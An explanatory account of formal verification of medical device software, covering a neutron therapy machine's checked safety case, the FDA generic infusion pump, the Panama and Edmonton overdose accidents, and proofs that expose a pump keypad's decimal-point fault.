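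By May 2001 the machine had delivered more than 9,000 beams under the new program, and its users had found ten more errors. The worst put the wrong dose or number of treatments into a patient's running record, and therapists noticed it on the first day. The program had also crashed twelve times just after the beam turned off, and the team had not found out why. The crashes harmed nobody, because the hardware keeps the machine safe when the program stops. Ten errors in 15,786 lines is about 0.6 per thousand lines, compared with 2.1 for an earlier treatment planning program from the same department, which was thoroughly tested but had no formal specification. Jacky and colleagues attribute the lower rate to formal methods and possibly to their automated tests. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two programs do different jobs and the later one was deliberately small.

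### A new program in an accelerator language

By 2013 the C program's platform was ageing and the hospital wanted to add new kinds of treatment, so the staff chose to rewrite the program in EPICS, a toolkit that large particle accelerators have used for decades. Jacky acknowledged in *EPICS-Based Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* that experienced EPICS developers do not use it for safety-critical control, and one of them had written that it "should never be relied on for safety-critical operations". Ernst, Grossman and colleagues add in *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System* that the staff ran into EPICS behaviour they could not explain and avoided the features involved.

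Jacky's defence was that the software plays only a limited part in keeping the machine safe. Before a treatment, the control program fetches the prescribed dose and sends it to a small controller, which loads it into a hardware register. During the treatment, a circuit compares the accumulating dose with the register and opens a relay to stop the beam when the two are equal. A second, independent circuit does the same, and a timer backs up both. The beam therefore stops at the right dose even if the software crashes during treatment, but if the software loads the wrong number, the circuits stop the beam at the wrong dose.

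An EPICS program is a network of records. Each record holds a value or a formula and passes its result to other records. The staff used only 19 kinds of record and banned any change to the network while the program runs. These restrictions made automatic proof possible. Every event leads to a bounded number of steps with no loops, so a tool can analyse all of them without anyone writing loop invariants. The new program behaved almost the same as the old one, so the staff could still work from the Z specification and a 240-page manual. It has more than 1,700 records and replaced the C program in July 2015.

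### Proofs and signed notes in one argument

Safety cases are usually long documents or diagrams whose logic people check by reading. *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers* (Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues, 2016) presents one whose logic a computer checks. It is meant to establish prescription safety, which means that during treatment the beam turns off if any machine setting moves outside the prescription's tolerances, unless the operator has given the manual override command.

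The override exists because a faulty sensor could otherwise stop a treatment unnecessarily. Once an operator overrides a setting, the property no longer protects the patient against an error in that setting, even if the alarm was real. The property also does not specify how soon the required "beam off" event must follow. That would have been a serious gap on the Therac-25, which could deliver a massive overdose in under a second, but Jacky reports that the neutron machine's dose rate is low enough for the delay to add a negligible dose.

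The argument has the form S ⇒ P, where P is prescription safety and S is a model of the whole system in Alloy, a specification language with a tool that searches for counterexamples. S combines many properties of individual components. For the couch angle, an embedded controller reads a sensor and sends the angle over a network to the control program, which compares it with the prescription. If the two differ too much, the program sends a message to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that switches circuits. The PLC's relay opens and its coil loses power, which opens a hard-wired relay and cuts the power to the cyclotron's accelerating field.

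The Alloy tool searched for any sequence of up to ten events that fits S and breaks P. It covered around 2<sup>2800</sup> states in seconds and found no such sequence. The search would miss a failure that needs more than ten events, but the team chose ten because it covers every known treatment scenario. They also had the tool produce example runs in which the beam stays on normally, stays on after an override, and shuts off. These runs show that the model permits some behaviour. If it contradicted itself and permitted none, any property would hold.

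Each component property in S needs support from outside the model. The team attached that support with a formula of this form:

evidence(tool, arguments) ⇒ component property

For example, under one formula, if the PLC analysis succeeds for relay 2754 and coil 1623, then the coil has no power whenever the relay is open. The safety case checker runs the analysis and records whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model doesn't require the coil to lose power, so Alloy can produce a run in which the beam stays on. An analysis tool can be a prover or a program that looks for a signed note, so one argument can combine very different kinds of evidence.

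| Component | What the argument needs from it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control program | Starts a beam shut-off on any out-of-tolerance reading | Solver proof for all inputs |
| Control program | Every record it refers to exists | Static check |
| Link from program to PLC | The program's interlock record connects to the right relay | Static check |
| PLC | Only the control program can change the relay, and opening it cuts power to the coil | Static analysis of the circuit logic |
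| Hard-wired relays | Cut the beam when the PLC's coil loses power | Expert reading of a circuit diagram |
| Embedded controllers, network, moving parts | Report settings and carry messages correctly | Expert approval and review of documents |

For expert evidence, a person inspects the component and writes a text file explaining the inspection, with a name and date. The tool checks only that the file exists. The manufacturer had installed the embedded controllers, and the hospital's engineers treat them as black boxes, so the argument relies on expert evidence for both the sensor readings at its start and the relays that stop the beam at its end. The hospital's lead engineer on the machine also read the Alloy model to confirm that it described the system.

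The checker gives a signed note the same logical weight as a proof, so people must judge whether each piece of evidence is good enough. If an argument needs ten properties, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 9.6%. Proving one of them beyond doubt lowers this only to 8.6%. Proof helps more when applied to the component most likely to be wrong, and Pernsteiner and colleagues used their strongest tool on the control program, which the engineers had just rewritten and would keep changing.

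### What the checks found

Some faults came to light before any tool examined the code. The first Alloy model omitted the assumption that the network delivers every message, and the Alloy tool found a run in which a lost message left the beam on with a setting out of tolerance. The team then added the assumption. In 2001 Jacky and colleagues had written that the machine's safety never depended on a message arriving, because each computer could detect lost contact and make its own equipment safe. The later system still had watchdog timers to catch a computer that stops or behaves erratically, but these might not detect a single lost message. The proof could not establish whether the network is reliable, but it required a general belief about the design to be stated as a precise claim, which an engineer had to sign.

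The team also found an error in the safety case itself. Their model had the control program open a separate PLC relay for couch and gantry errors. When they looked for the relay's number to attach evidence, they discovered that the relay did not exist, because the software combines those errors with others before it sends anything to the PLC. In a safety case written in prose, this mistake could have gone unnoticed for years.

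The check for missing records took only 57 lines of code of its own and found 59 references to records missing from the program. EPICS does not report these, because it treats a missing record as belonging to another installation on the network. Of the 59 references, 53 were to records in other installations, and three were harmless leftovers. The last three came from a misspelled name that would have hidden certain error conditions from the operator.

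The most dangerous fault was in the check on the gantry angle. With prescribed angle A, measured angle B and a tolerance of one degree, the program accepted the angle if

|A − B| ≤ 1 or |A − (360 − B)| ≤ 1

The programmer included the second test because 0° and 360° are the same position, and it works for that case, since A = 0 and B = 360 give a difference of zero. But it also accepts the mirror image of any prescribed angle, so the beam could enter the wrong side of the patient. For example, it accepts a measured 200° for a prescribed 160°, because 160 − (360 − 200) is zero. A correct second test would be 360 − |A − B| ≤ 1, which rejects this pair because the left side is 320.

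A tester who tried only 0° and 360° would have seen the right answer. In whole degrees, only three of the 360 readings trigger the fault for a typical prescription, so a random pair of angles would expose it about once in 120 tries. Jacky, Banerian and colleagues describe in *Automatic Formal Verification for EPICS* how the solver-based checker avoids this problem. It turns the program into one formula that relates outputs to inputs, adds the condition that the property fails, and gives the result to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds for every input. For the gantry, the checker returned a counterexample with a prescribed angle of 312° and a measured angle of 48°.

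Jacky and colleagues list this fault among the errors that reviews, unit tests and system tests had missed. But the hospital's engineers had already found it, early in the new software's first production run, and told the computer scientists only that the gantry code contained a bug. So when the checker found the fault, the computer scientists already knew roughly where to look. The checker would probably have caught it before that run if the relevant part of the safety case had been ready.

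The checker found a fault in array calculations that no one had known about. The program used a library operation that keeps the elements of an array between two positions. According to the documentation, the upper position was included, but the library version at the hospital left it out. The control program gave correct results only because of this bug. The checker followed the documentation and so reported that the beam might stay on when a setting was out of tolerance. The engineers could not safely upgrade the library until they had changed the program. Jacky and colleagues describe the mismatch as a change of convention between versions, and report that the engineers corrected the program when they later upgraded.

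The disagreement was lucky, because the checker's proofs apply to its own reimplementation of EPICS and not to the version that runs in the hospital. If the checker had copied the old behaviour and the hospital had then installed the new library, the proof would have succeeded and the beam could have stayed on.

The team therefore tested their understanding of EPICS. They wrote a mathematical definition of the parts they used, generated more than 20 million small EPICS programs at random, and compared what each did with what the definition allowed. They found dozens of differences, mostly caused by their own misreadings of the manual. None affected the therapy program. They also tested the checker by planting errors in programs, which exposed a few errors in the checker. An engineer can also miss a fault by stating a property too narrowly, because the proof will succeed if a condition excludes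 the failing case. Jacky and colleagues say that the machine's one overall safety requirement breaks down into hundreds of detailed ones, so there are many chances to make this mistake.

### More than thirty years without a serious error

Pernsteiner and colleagues report no serious misadministration due to the machine or its control system in over 30 years. Most of that record cannot be due to proof. For the first 15 years the machine ran on the manufacturer's Fortran program, for which the hospital had no detailed specification. For the next 16 it ran on a C program whose design was checked mostly by eye. The machine-checked safety case appeared about a year after an EPICS program replaced the C program.

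The record also covers too few patients to rule out rare serious errors. *University of Washington Clinical Neutron Facility*, a report on the first 26 years, says that 2,836 patients had received neutron therapy. Even if none of 3,000 patients suffers a serious error, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

Several other protections could explain the record equally well. Therapists cannot enter or edit a prescription at the console, which prevents the kind of slip that set off the Tyler overdoses. They position the patient and the gantry by hand and eye, so they have a chance to notice a wrong angle. Relays cut the beam without software. The staff run end-to-end tests every day and other tests weekly, monthly and yearly. The engineers who maintain the machine work in the building and know the machine well. A manufacturer could copy the proofs,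 but it could not reproduce these conditions if it sold a thousand machines to hospitals without such staff.

The safety case is better evidence about particular faults than about the machine's overall safety. It revealed that the program depended on a library bug, which the people who knew the program best had not noticed. The safety case and its tools took only 2,700 lines of code, and the whole check runs in less than an hour on a laptop, so engineers can repeat it after every change.

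The machine is still in use. *Neutron Dosimetry and Intensity Modulated Neutron Therapy (IMNT)* (Lehnert, 2026) reports over 3,500 patients treated since 1984 and more than 98% of scheduled beams delivered. The University of Washington's *UW Medical Cyclotron Facility* page describes it as the only fast neutron therapy centre in the United States and one of two in clinical use worldwide. Since October 2022 it has offered intensity-modulated treatment, which varies the dose across the beam to spare healthy organs, and 90–95% of its patients now receive it. This required upgrades to the control system and the leaves, so the 2016 result does not automatically apply to the present software. Staff also check the new treatment plans by irradiating a plastic plate with the planned beams, scanning the radioactive carbon this produces, and comparing the pattern with a simulation. A leaf in the wrong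 place should show up in the scan whether the cause is a software bug, a worn motor or a false assumption in a proof.

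## The generic infusion pump: from a proved design to running code

The Seattle engineers wrote proofs about one machine in their own building, but infusion pumps are mass-produced. American hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million external pumps in 2006, from many manufacturers. According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I recalls, for defects reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Another 70 were Class II, where the likely harm is temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) counts more than 500 deaths in the adverse event reports.

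The figures do not measure how much of this harm came from software. Some events may have been user errors, and the FDA listed software defects, confusing interfaces and mechanical or electrical failures as the most common problems without counting each kind. Its software examples include alarms that failed to sound and a "key bounce" fault, in which a pump sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two, so a nurse's entry of 10 could become 100.

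The FDA concluded that dealing with pumps one failure at a time had not worked. Part of its response was the Generic Infusion Pump project, in which FDA staff and university researchers designed pump software that belonged to no manufacturer, so anyone could inspect it. For pumps that deliver patient-controlled analgesia, they published a list of hazards, 97 safety requirements in English, and a model of the software in Stateflow, a commercial language for drawing state machines. Manufacturers could adapt the model or check their own software against it.

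### One requirement, from English to a checked query

Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, tried to turn this design into a working pump. Three of them worked at the FDA and the others at the University of Pennsylvania. Stateflow has no precise mathematical definition, so they translated the model by hand into timed automata, which the model checker UPPAAL can analyse.

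A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. A transition between states can depend on a clock's value, and a state can have a limit on how long the machine may stay in it. For example, when a nurse pauses the pump, a clock times the pause, and the automaton must move to an alarm state when the limit is reached. The team used four automata, for the self-test at power-on, the drug check, the programming of the dose and the infusion itself. Together they have more than 50 states and 100 transitions.

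One FDA requirement reads "No normal bolus doses should be administered when the pump is alarming". A bolus is the extra dose a patient requests by pressing a button. The team turned the requirement into this query:

`A[] !(ISSM.BolusRequest && CDR.Alrm-UnknownDrug)`

A[] means "in every state the model can reach", the exclamation mark means "not", and && means "and". ISSM is the automaton for the infusion, and CDR is the one for the drug check. The query therefore means that the model never handles a bolus request while the unknown-drug alarm is on, and UPPAAL confirmed this.

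The query checks only one of the alarms that the English sentence covers. That alarm, for an unknown drug, belongs to a stage that the pump must complete before any infusion starts, so it would be surprising if the property failed. The harder cases are alarms that begin during a bolus, such as an empty reservoir, an open door or a blocked line, because the patient is then protected only if the motor stops. Another FDA requirement is that the pump must stop immediately after a fault, without finishing its current stroke. The team could not check that requirement because the model does not represent pump strokes.

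Other requirements changed when the team formalized them. The FDA wanted the self-test to take no longer than a set time. The model doesn't include the tests themselves, so the team checked instead that the pump raises an alarm if the self-test overruns. The FDA also wanted an alarm when the calculated volume in the reservoir falls to a set level. The model omits the component that calculates the volume, so the team proved only that the alarm follows when that component reports a low volume. If the component overestimates the volume, the reservoir can run dry without an alarm, even though the proof holds.

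### Twenty requirements out of 97

The team verified 20 of the 97 requirements and sorted the rest by what stood in the way.

| Requirements | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formalised and verified | 20 | Alert if the pump stays paused for more than t minutes |
| Could be formalised, but the model lacks the detail | 23 | Recalculate the remaining volume at the start of every bolus |
| Not suited to formalising; checked on the finished pump | 31 | Stamp each log entry with the date and time |
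| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Keep interruptions at low flow "minimal" |

The 31 requirements in the third row reflect the limits of the method as much as those of proof in general. A timed automaton is poorly suited to stating that every log entry has a date, but a programmer using deductive verification could write this as a contract on the logging routine. The last 23 are too vague to prove or test. For example, nobody can tell whether a pump complies until somebody decides how small a "minimal" interruption is.

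All 20 verified requirements held, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the team used those safety requirements to fill in timeout values missing from the FDA's model. A model with an alarm at t minutes will pass a check for an alarm after t minutes unless something else in the model interferes. The team made a more useful discovery earlier. The FDA's model had no repeated alerts in several states where the pump waits for input, although one requirement calls for them. The designers had never settled whether the main controller or the user interface should give these alerts.

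### From the model to a pump

The team then used the TIMES tool to generate C code from the automata. The program repeatedly checks a table of transitions and takes those whose conditions are true. Generating the code leaves programmers fewer chances to misread the design.

The team had difficulty connecting the program to the outside world. To check the model, they had added an automaton for the pump's surroundings that could press any button or report any fault at any moment. This was a much safer assumption than the one in the Therac-25 model, where the nurse never corrects a mistake. But TIMES generates code for the whole closed system, and the code for the surroundings was too intertwined with the rest to remove. The team replaced the links between the two with shared variables and wrote "glue code" by hand to connect these variables to the real buttons, clock and motor. Kim and colleagues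 describe this as the most error-prone part of the work.

They argue that the glue code preserves the model's behaviour, but they do not prove it. In their published outline, one thread checks that the pump is infusing normally and then sets a variable to request a bolus. If an alarm started between those two steps, the variable would stay set, and the pump could give the bolus when infusion resumed, although the patient had not pressed the button again. The actual program may have a lock that prevents this. The UPPAAL result does not cover this case, because the variable and the two threads are not in the model.

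The team installed the program on hardware from a used infusion pump and tested it. To plan the tests, they had the model checker try to prove that a given state was unreachable, and the counterexample gave them a sequence of inputs that led to that state. In the test they describe in detail, they paused the pump for longer than the limit, and it entered the alarm state as required.

### Fifty-three late boluses out of sixty

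A UPPAAL model treats inputs and outputs as instantaneous. On a real pump, the software checks the button and the operating system runs the control program only at intervals, and the motor takes time to respond. Kim (2015), a member of the team, measured the effect in a doctoral dissertation, *Safety-Assured Model-Based Development of Real-Time Embedded Software*. Kim proved in UPPAAL that an infusion starts within 500 milliseconds of a bolus request, generated the code, and ran it on a Baxter syringe pump with an oscilloscope attached. The infusion started too late in 53 of 60 requests. The delays ranged from 456 to 748 milliseconds and averaged 610.

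The theorem still holds for the model, but it does not apply to the pump, because the pump violates the assumption that inputs and outputs take no time. Kim repaired this in two ways.

One was to put the delays into the model. The enlarged model failed the 500-millisecond check, as the pump had, but Kim could prove a limit of 1,430 milliseconds. That limit is nearly twice the longest measured delay because it allows for every delay reaching its maximum at once, a case that 60 trials could easily miss.

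The other approach was to keep the original limits and adjust the software's timers, shortening some and lengthening others, to allow for the hardware's delays. In this experiment the infusion had to start between 150 and 470 milliseconds after the request. Kim measured delays of 50 to 151 milliseconds for the button and 100 to 303 for starting the motor. At their slowest, these add up to 454 milliseconds, which leaves 16 for the software. At their fastest they add up to 150, so the software doesn't need to wait. A solver calculated the allowed ranges for all the timers together. The software's minimum bolus time rose from 300 to 505 milliseconds, because a motor that starts late and stops promptly delivers a shorter bolus than the timer sets. Kim ran each version of the code 20 times.

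| Requirement | Allowed (ms) | Code from the original model (ms) | Code with adjusted timers (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press to start of bolus | 150–470 | 603–843 | 155–459 |
| Length of bolus | 300–750 | 603–907 | 595–619 |
| Button press to end of bolus | 450–1,220 | 1,400–1,710 | 747–1,070 |

A patient would hardly notice a bolus that starts a third of a second late. Kim also uses limits of 100, 470 and 500 milliseconds for the same event in different experiments, so the limits look like illustrations rather than clinical thresholds. The length of the bolus matters more, since the motor pushes drug for as long as it runs. At a constant speed, a bolus of 907 milliseconds delivers 21% more drug than the longest one allowed.

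The timing guarantee depends on the delays Kim measured, so he goes too far in writing that code with adjusted timers needs no further checking for timing deviations. If a later button press took 160 milliseconds instead of 151, the slowest start would come at 479 milliseconds and break the limit. Kim measured each delay 20 times, so at the 95% confidence level, as many as one press in seven could take longer than the longest one he recorded.

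Software alone could not meet some of the requirements. The FDA's hazard analysis relies on a flow sensor to catch several causes of over- and under-infusion, but none of the three commercial pumps that Kim compared had one. He concludes that these pumps cannot satisfy the requirements for alarms when the flow is wrong. But the requirements begin "If the pump is equipped with a flow rate sensor", so in strict logic a pump without a sensor satisfies them automatically. It would pass a formal check even though a nurse would still have to watch the flow.

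### Checking the compiled program

Even if the C code matches the model, the compiled program that the processor runs, known as object code, may not. One way to address this is to verify the object code itself. *Formal Verification Techniques for Safety Critical Medical Device Software Control* (2016), a thesis from North Dakota State University, does this for software that controls medical devices.

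The method treats both the specification and the object code as transition systems. A refinement map is a function that matches each state of the object code, meaning the contents of registers and memory, to a state of the specification. One step in the specification, such as moving from "infusing" to "alarm", may take hundreds of machine instructions. The proof must therefore show that each instruction either matches a permitted step of the specification or leaves the specification's state unchanged, and that the program cannot run forever without making progress.

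Such a proof removes the compiler and the code generator from the trusted base. The glue code no longer needs a separate argument either, if the object code under analysis includes it. The engineer must instead trust that the mathematical model of the processor's instructions and the refinement map are correct.

Later work at the same university addressed timing and the requirements written in English. *Timed Refinement for Verification of Real-Time Object Code Programs* (Dubasi, 2018) automates the checking of programs driven by interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop one task for another. In thirty case studies, the functional checks took less than a second each once the method had reduced the size of the model. *Synthesis of Specifications and Refinement Maps for Real-Time Object Code Verification* derives formal specifications from infusion pump requirements in ordinary language,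 a step its author calls a big gap. Even with these methods, the pump's buttons and motors still have to be measured.

### The T34 syringe driver

The most recent study to build on the generic pump is *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025), a master's dissertation from Swansea University. Jean adapted the generic requirements to the T34, a small battery-powered syringe driver that nurses use in palliative care to deliver drugs over 24 hours, and wrote a program to meet them. The program's logs date from 2022.

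SPARK is a restricted form of the programming language Ada with a built-in prover. Its developers rank verification results in five levels. Stone means that the code obeys the restrictions, and Bronze means that the flow of data through it is free of certain errors. Silver means that the code cannot have run-time errors, which sound static analysis can also guarantee. Gold requires proof of the contracts that state what the code should do, and Platinum requires a complete proof of the program.

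The three main parts of Jean's program, which handle syringe data, the display and overall control, reached Silver. The display's result has an exception, because Jean disregarded the rule violations that the prover reported for it. The display uses a graphics library outside the proof.

Proof at Silver does not guarantee a safe dose. The routine that sets the flow rate divides the volume in the syringe by 24 hours, and at Silver the division cannot fail. Jean also wrote a contract requiring the result to be above zero and no more than 5 mL per hour, the device's maximum. A faulty routine that always returned 5 would satisfy that contract, yet it would empty a 22 mL syringe in under four and a half hours instead of a day. To rule this out, the contract must state that the rate equals the volume divided by 24.

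Jean had no access to the manufacturer's specification and worked from training guidelines and the device's visible behaviour. The program simulates the T34 on a laptop, with checkboxes in place of its sensors. It therefore shows that a student can reach Silver on this kind of software, but gives no evidence about the T34s in use.

### Has anyone sold such a pump?

Neither the FDA nor the university teams name a manufacturer that has sold a pump built this way. The PRECISE Center at Pennsylvania opened its models, code and safety cases to manufacturers, and Murugesan, Heimdahl and colleagues (2014) offered their development documents for the generic pump as a reference for industry and regulators. But Masci, Ayoub and colleagues, who worked on the pump's user interface, wrote that the design "is not yet a real medical device". *Formal analysis of Fresenius infusion pump (FIP)* (2013) describes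 industrial practice as based on testing, and the North Dakota thesis reported three years later that formal methods were not widely used for safety-critical medical devices. A manufacturer could have used the generic design without disclosing it, since companies rarely publish their code.

Size is one likely obstacle. Jones, Jetley and Abraham (2010), in *A Formal Methods-based verification approach to medical device software analysis*, say that some infusion pumps have more than 170,000 lines of code, while the verified model has about 50 states and omits the user interface and the detection of alarm conditions. A company with a pump already on the market would have to replace code it had spent years testing. Kim argues that modelling would pay for itself by making coding, testing and regulatory review cheaper, but he did not measure the costs.

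## Overdoses that began with data entry: Panama and Edmonton

The verified model of the generic infusion pump omitted the user interface, so its proofs did not cover errors in what the nurse entered. Data entry errors have killed patients, and investigators have documented two such accidents in detail. At a cancer hospital in Panama in 2000 and 2001, physicists traced shielding blocks into a planning program in a way its manual did not describe, and patients received about twice the intended radiation. In Edmonton, Canada, in 2006, a nurse entered a daily volume as an hourly rate, and a patient received four days of chemotherapy in four hours. Proofs about the interface could have helped in both cases, but much more in Panama.

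### Panama: two loops in the same direction

Panama asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help in May 2001. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), written by a team of doctors and physicists, is the main account of the accident. The hospital, the Instituto Oncológico Nacional, treated pelvic cancers with gamma rays from a cobalt machine, usually from four directions. Shielding blocks covered the parts of each beam that would have hit healthy tissue. Multidata's planning program, RTP/2, calculated how long each beam had to stay on to deliver the prescribed dose. A physicist entered each block by tracing its outline on an electronic tablet.

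When the program also had to draw the dose distribution, it accepted at most four blocks per beam, and one oncologist wanted five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, knowing that this would make the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that they could enter all the blocks as a single outline by tracing around the inner edges of the blocks and then around the outer edges. The program accepted this and drew a diagram with every block in the right place. It calculated about the right treatment time if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but roughly doubled the time, without warning, if they ran in the same direction.

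The IAEA team reproduced the fault on a square beam 15 cm on each side. When both loops ran in the same direction, the calculated dose at a depth of 10 cm fell to half its proper value, so the program doubled the treatment time. This happened even with one small block in a corner, which should hardly affect the centre of the beam.

Consultants from the MD Anderson cancer centre in Houston could not fully explain the fault, but they suspected that the program mishandled scattered radiation. One possible explanation that fits the tests is that it miscalculated the blocked area. A common way to compute the area inside an outline is to add up small pieces on the way round, so that a clockwise loop counts as positive and an anticlockwise loop as negative. Suppose four corner blocks cover 36 cm² of a 225 cm² beam, leaving 189 cm² open. Loops in opposite directions give 225 − 189 = 36, the true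 blocked area. Loops in the same direction give 225 + 189 = 414, nearly twice the area of the whole beam. A program that removed the scatter from 414 cm² would calculate far too low a dose at depth. For a single block of 4 cm², the same error gives 446, close to 414, which would fit the team's finding that block size made little difference. A drawing routine that shades the space between the loops would produce the same correct picture either way.

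The hospital treated 28 patients with times calculated this way. By 1 June 2001, eight had died. The team judged that radiation had probably killed at least five, mainly by injuring the bowel. It attributed one death to cancer and had too little information about the other two. Severe complications are common above the equivalent of 65 to 70 gray (one gray is 100 rads) in standard daily fractions, and 25 of the 28 had received more than 70 gray. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some possibly fatal.

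The requirement was that each patient receive the prescribed dose. The program's specification was, in effect, to calculate the correct treatment time from a set of outlines, each describing one block. This depended on the domain assumption that users would trace each block separately, which they did not do. The manual set the limit of four blocks but gave no instructions for tracing them. Multidata also assumed that users would verify the results independently, and a disclaimer in the manual made them responsible for doing so. The hospital's physicists checked that they had copied the computer's times correctly, but nobody checked whether the computer had calculated them correctly.

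In February 2001, while the overdoses were still happening, auditors compared the program's calculations with measured doses, including a beam with one block, and found agreement within 2.1%. They missed the fault because they did not know about the new way of entering blocks, which nobody had written down. Doctors had noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients in November 2000 and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong until March 2001, although the overdosed patients' treatment times were about twice as long as those of patients with similar cancers whose blocks had been entered separately.

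A proof that the program calculates the right time for separately traced blocks would probably have succeeded, and the fault would have remained. According to the manual, the calculation also doesn't depend on whether an outline runs clockwise or anticlockwise. That may have been true even of the double loop, because reversing the whole outline leaves its two loops running in the same direction as each other. It would have been more useful to try to prove that, for any outline, the program either rejects it or calculates with the same blocked area that it draws on the screen. That attempt would have failed on the double loop. The programmer could then have made the program reject any outline that crosses itself, as a path that goes twice round in the same direction must. The IAEA recommended on-screen warnings for departures from the instructions. The program had all the information it needed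 to detect the mistake, so a proof could have done without the assumption about how physicists trace blocks.

### Edmonton: 28.8 instead of 1.2

On 31 July 2006 a 43-year-old woman with cancer at the back of the nose received chemotherapy at a hospital that Medical News Today identifies as the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton. She was to go home with a portable pump that would deliver 5,250 mg of the drug fluorouracil over four days. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada (ISMP Canada), a non-profit organisation, reconstructed what happened. According to ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), the order gave only the total dose, so the nurse had to work out the pump rate from the concentration, 45.57 mg/mL:

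- 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg per day
- 1,312.5 mg ÷ 45.57 mg/mL = 28.8 mL per day
- 28.8 mL ÷ 24 hours = 1.2 mL per hour

The nurse left out the last step and entered 28.8 mL per hour. The label on the bag seemed to confirm this rate because the pharmacy had printed the 24-hour volume prominently, with the hourly rate after it in parentheses. A second nurse, on the way to another task, could not find a calculator, checked the sum mentally and on paper, and agreed. The dose was 5,250 ÷ 45.57 = 115.2 mL of solution, which lasts four hours at 28.8 mL per hour. The infusion began between 2:30 and 3 in the afternoon, and between 6:30 and 7 the patient heard the pump beeping and found the bag empty. Fluorouracil had no antidote, and the patient died on 22 August.

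The requirement was that she receive the drug over four days. The pump was specified to deliver the entered number of millilitres per hour, and it did. The domain assumption, that the entered number was the prescribed hourly rate, was false. A proof that the software met its specification would have remained valid throughout the overdose, as it would if a nurse typed the wrong concentration into the painkiller pump.

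ISMP Canada then asked experienced nurses to program the same model of pump from the same label. In three of five trials, the nurse entered something wrong. One tried to enter 1.2 in a mode that expected milligrams per hour, but the pump rejected it because the minimum was 5. Another entered 28.8 mL per hour and never noticed the error, even after reading the rate aloud, confirming it to a colleague playing the second checker, and agreeing that it made sense for a four-day infusion. Five trials are too few to estimate how often nurses make this mistake, but they show that a nurse did not have to be unusually careless to make it.

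The organisation also found seven similar deaths. In one, staff programmed 83.3 mL per hour instead of 83.3 mg per hour, and a five-day infusion finished in under three hours. In three others, they used the wrong pump. Such accidents continued. A trade magazine, Managed Healthcare Executive, describes a 2015 case in which a patient received 4,500 mg within two hours instead of over 46 hours. ISMP Canada (2021) analysed further reports of severe harm or death involving portable pumps from 2016 to 2021.

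An engineer could specify and prove several properties that would have made a difference in Edmonton, but each still depends partly on the people using the pump.

| Property of the pump | Effect on an entry of 28.8 mL/h | What must still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects malformed numbers | None, because 28.8 is a well-formed number | The nurse calculated correctly |
| Shows the unit beside the number | Perhaps none; the nurse in the trial read out "28.8 mL per hour" | The nurse notices the unit |
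| Shows how long the infusion will last | The screen shows 4 hours | The nurse reads it and recalls the four-day order |
| Refuses fluorouracil above 150 mg per hour | The pump refuses, because the entry gives 1,312 mg per hour | The pump has the right drug and concentration |
| Asks for volume and duration, then calculates the rate | The nurse never enters a rate, and the pump calculates 1.2 mL/h | The nurse enters 96 hours and the right volume |

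The 150 mg limit is only an illustration. The Edmonton patient should have received about 55 mg per hour and the 2015 patient about 98, so the limit would have allowed both prescriptions but not the actual rates of 1,312 and at least 2,250 mg per hour. A limit in millilitres would have worked less well, because 28.8 mL per hour was an ordinary rate for other infusions at the clinic. The Edmonton pump had no dose limits and did not display the duration. ISMP Canada recommended both safeguards, as well as removing the 24-hour volume from the labels.

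The pharmacist who first reviewed the order also made a mistake, but a technician noticed it because the pharmacy computer had calculated a different volume. The nurses had no independently calculated number to check theirs against, only a label that showed the wrong answer as well as the right one.

### Proving properties of a keypad

Formal verification can also cover the user interface. Paolo Masci, Michael Harrison, Harold Thimbleby, Paul Curzon and their colleagues have applied it to infusion pumps, partly in collaboration with the FDA. The clearest example is *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, by Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014). The team, which included two FDA employees, analysed the number pad of an unnamed commercial pump, starting from the roughly 2,000 lines of C++ code that handle its keys and display.

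They first translated the code by hand into the language of PVS, a proof assistant. The translation describes the pump's state with five items: the text on the display, the stored number, whether the user has entered a decimal point, the number of decimal digits, and whether the pump is showing an error. Each key becomes a function that takes one state and returns the next. Before the user enters a decimal point, for example, a digit key multiplies the stored number by ten and adds the digit, so pressing 1 and then 7 gives 17. The decimal point key works only while the number is below 100, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged.

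Next they chose two principles from research on how people use machines. Consistency means that the same key has the same effect in equivalent situations, and feedback means that users can tell what their actions did. For the decimal point key, the two principles together become a short formula:

pointRegistered(s′) OR errorMode(s′)

Here s′ is the state just after someone presses the key. The formula must be true for every state the pump can reach, so each press must either register a decimal point or produce an error.

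To check all the reachable states, the researchers grouped them into a few classes, such as "below 100, no decimal point, no error". They used PVS to help work out which classes each key press could lead to and whether the formula held in each. The formula failed in the class where the number was already 100 or more. They read a sequence of keys, 1 0 0 . 1, off the path leading to that class and tried it on the real pump. The pump ignored the decimal point and stored 10 × 100 + 1 = 1001.

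| Keys pressed | What the pump did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100.1 | Stored 1001 | Ten times the intended number |
| 200.1 | Showed the error "HIGH" | Misleading, since the pump accepts numbers up to 1,200 |
| 9.9.1 | Stored 9.91 | About a tenth of the intended number if the user meant 99.1 |
| 10.09 | Stored 10 | Less than 1% too low, but with no notice |

The first two faults are both caused by a lost decimal point. An entry of 200.1 becomes 2001, which is over the maximum, so the pump rejects it for the wrong reason. Entries from 100.1 to 119.9 are more dangerous because the resulting numbers are ten times too large but still within the range.

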